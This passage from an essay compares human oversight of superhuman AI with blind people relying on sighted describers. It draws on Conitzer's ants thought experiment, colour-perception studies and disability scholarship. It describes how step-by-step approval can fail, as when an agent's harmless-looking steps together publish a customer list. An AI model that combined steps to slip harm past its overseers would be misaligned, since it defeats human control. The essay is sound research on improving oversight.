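Critics of the comparison point out that a blind person can usually find someone who sees. A sighted witness can settle a particular question and show how often a channel of information is wrong. In the animal experiment, sighted people's answers served as the standard for several tasks. If only a superhuman model understands its work, nobody can supply such a standard. People could inspect any part of the work and still not recognise a mistake in it.

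This difference is serious, but it arises only when no person understands the work. A novice who supervises a coding agent can ask an experienced programmer, much as Laura called a volunteer about her blanket. Someone could judge a sample of most work that people now delegate to AI, though perhaps slowly and expensively.

A standard can also come from something other than a witness. Nobody can explain the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis from end to end, yet the proof checkers show that it is correct. The sharks' scales are a more modest example, since most of the sighted witnesses were wrong about them.

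Another AI could do the checking in place of a human witness, but leading models often make the same mistakes, so its check would be less independent than a sighted volunteer's check on an app. Losing the human witness therefore does the most damage where there is no formal check and no early outcome to judge by, as with a 30-year plan for a country's economy.

### Ants with human helpers

When a volunteer tells someone that a stain is to the left of their hand, both people know what a stain is and where left is. Critics argue that a person and a superhuman model might not share such a vocabulary.

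Blind people don't always share a describer's concepts either. According to Alharbi and colleagues, developers train common object recognisers mostly on objects made and used in the West. Alharbi and colleagues also cite estimates that commercial text recognition is 99% accurate for printed English but less than 75% accurate for printed Arabic. In these cases the describer lacks a concept that the user has, and better training data would help.

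Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a gap that no data would close. The essay supposes that ants had somehow managed to align humans with their interests, and consists largely of imaginary memoirs by the humans who serve them. Four of the seven show how different arrangements go wrong:

- Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on farms and release them next to ant colonies. The ants have no way to understand what a farm is.
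- Humans who may only provide information tell the ants where to find food and predators. They can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus.
- Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise lead infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal is off-limits, and many colonies collapse.
- Humans who try to do what the ants would want if they understood more set up a council to work this out. It decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light, though its members disagree.

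Conitzer mainly discusses how people could instruct a superintelligent AI, but the same problem affects how they would check its work. The second arrangement resembles a describer that only answers questions, and the third resembles approval before each action. The helpers in these two memoirs are trying to protect the ants, so their failure doesn't depend on deception.

The analogy may make the overseer's position look worse than it is, because people, unlike ants, can write things down, ask for definitions and build instruments such as the microscopes that let them see bacteria. Conitzer considers whether language, culture and help from AI could let human understanding keep growing, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions. But this would require that nothing important be permanently beyond human understanding, and Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident of that.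 The essay gives the example of quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. But the example also supports the more hopeful view, because physicists can test the theory's predictions and engineers can use it to build lasers.

Locke's trumpet story is about an untranslatable concept too, but the experiments suggest that such concepts can be partly translated. People who have never seen scarlet can learn how colours relate to each other, to objects and to human purposes. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who lost their sight early also tend to think that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly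 than sighted people do. An overseer might likewise manage with the part of a model's concept that can be translated.

Blind children grow up among people who use colour words every day for purposes the children share, whereas a model's concept may have no name and no community of speakers. Even if someone could define it in familiar terms, the definition might be too long to use. People already face a mild form of this problem with the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the formal classification of finite simple groups.

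Conitzer also describes the reverse situation, in which an AI far exceeds people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. The AI would then depend on people's reports. An overseer who couldn't follow the AI's reasoning about how to care for a dying patient might still know whether the patient was frightened.

### Steps that people can follow

Defenders of the comparison can also reply that the work could be broken into steps people understand, so the overseer would not need the concept behind the whole. A Lean proof is the clearest success of this approach, because valid steps guarantee a valid conclusion.

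In most plans, steps that are safe individually are not guaranteed to be safe together. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder, and a week later makes the folder public so that a client can download a brochure. Each step is easy to understand and seems reasonable, but together they publish the customer list. To catch this, an overseer has to consider steps in combination. A plan with 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps, which would take about 55 hours to review at ten seconds per pair, and some faults arise only from three or more steps together.

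Conitzer raises a similar possibility about the helpers who are allowed to take only recognisable actions. These helpers might steer ants towards an anteater in order to kill the anteater at the last moment. The ants would recognise every movement without understanding the plan.

Decomposition also has a drawback when it works as intended. If overseers reject every step they can't understand, they give up the equivalent of the antifungal. They could instead let the AI teach them the missing concept before they decide, as a doctor might explain infection to someone who had never heard of it. This takes time, and they would have to check the lesson against something other than the AI's word.

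### Touching the same object

Blind people can check what a describer tells them because touch and hearing put them in contact with the same objects the describer sees. Laura could scratch at the stain, and a person can shake a can to tell whether it holds beans or corn. Someone who receives an abstract strategy has no physical object to test in this way.

The animal experiment offers some support for this objection. Blind and sighted people agreed most about the animals' shape, which people can feel, and least about their colour. This fits Locke's view that a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, because they had felt other shapes, but could not learn its colour. Kim and colleagues favour a different explanation, that an animal's kind predicts its shape better than its colour, but acknowledge that their data don't fully rule out Locke's.

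On either explanation, colour is a better model than shape for work that people can't understand. The blind participants understood colour well in general but were unreliable about the colours of particular objects. An overseer in the same position could judge whether a report was plausible, but would often need an instrument to find out whether it was true.

Abstract work may still have consequences that people can observe directly, just as a patient can notice that a fever has gone without understanding the drug. Observing these consequences gives people some evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account, though the consequences may come late and reflect only part of what the model did.

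People also have to learn which signals belong together. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them on first gaining sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who had little or no eyesight until doctors treated them. After treatment, they could tell objects apart by sight but could not at first match them to objects they knew by touch. A new readout from an AI system could pose the same difficulty, even if it were accurate and concerned something the overseer already knew well.

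### Blindness is not ignorance

Some disability scholars would object to the comparison. People often use "blind" to mean "ignorant". *Blindness*, an essay on the word's role in disability studies, illustrates this habit with Oedipus, who puts out his eyes once he has figuratively gained sight. In a comment under Biopolitical Philosophy's *Bird Box's Mental Illness Problem* (2019), the philosopher Shelley Tremain writes that such metaphors equate blindness with a lack of knowledge and erase blind people as knowers, and that this is the main problem, rather than offence.

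In *Metaphorically Speaking*, Schalk (2013) argues that disability metaphors can also cause problems for the arguments that rely on them. Philosophers have used imaginary blind people in thought experiments for centuries. *Is There a Bat in Your Bias* (Blog of the APA, 2019) asks philosophers to check these thought experiments for bias, and quotes the writer Georgina Kleege, who says that the imaginary blind man's role is "to highlight the importance of sight".

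The objection is right about any comparison that treats blindness as a model of not knowing, because people in the experiments on colour and animals who had never seen still knew a great deal about appearance. A fairer comparison is with lacking access to particular facts. The Word user understands footers and only needs to be told where this page number is.

Alharbi and colleagues go further and question whether the difficulty belongs to the person at all. They use Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's idea of "misfitting", which attributes the problem to a mismatch between a body and an environment made for other bodies. A blind person fits badly with software that developers built for sighted people and trained on sighted people's data. The idea is also useful for AI oversight. An agent that produces thousands of lines of uncommented code is hard to supervise partly because nobody designed its output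 for a reader. Its developers can change that, but they can't remove a limit on what humans can understand, if there is one.

Blind people's experience offers expertise as well as an analogy. They have long practice in deciding which reports to trust, when to bring in another person and what not to delegate. Alharbi and colleagues call this "epistemic work". Researchers have made little use of this expertise. Alharbi and colleagues cite a review of smart assistive technologies for visual access in which 82% of the studies did not involve blind people.

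Developers of AI agents could hire blind people to test how their systems report on their own work, including systems meant for sighted users. When an agent editing a web page reports only "done", a sighted tester can glance at the page and may never notice how little the agent told them. A blind tester would have to rely on the agent's reports to learn whether, for example, the footer was right, and could tell the developers which questions the agent failed to answer.
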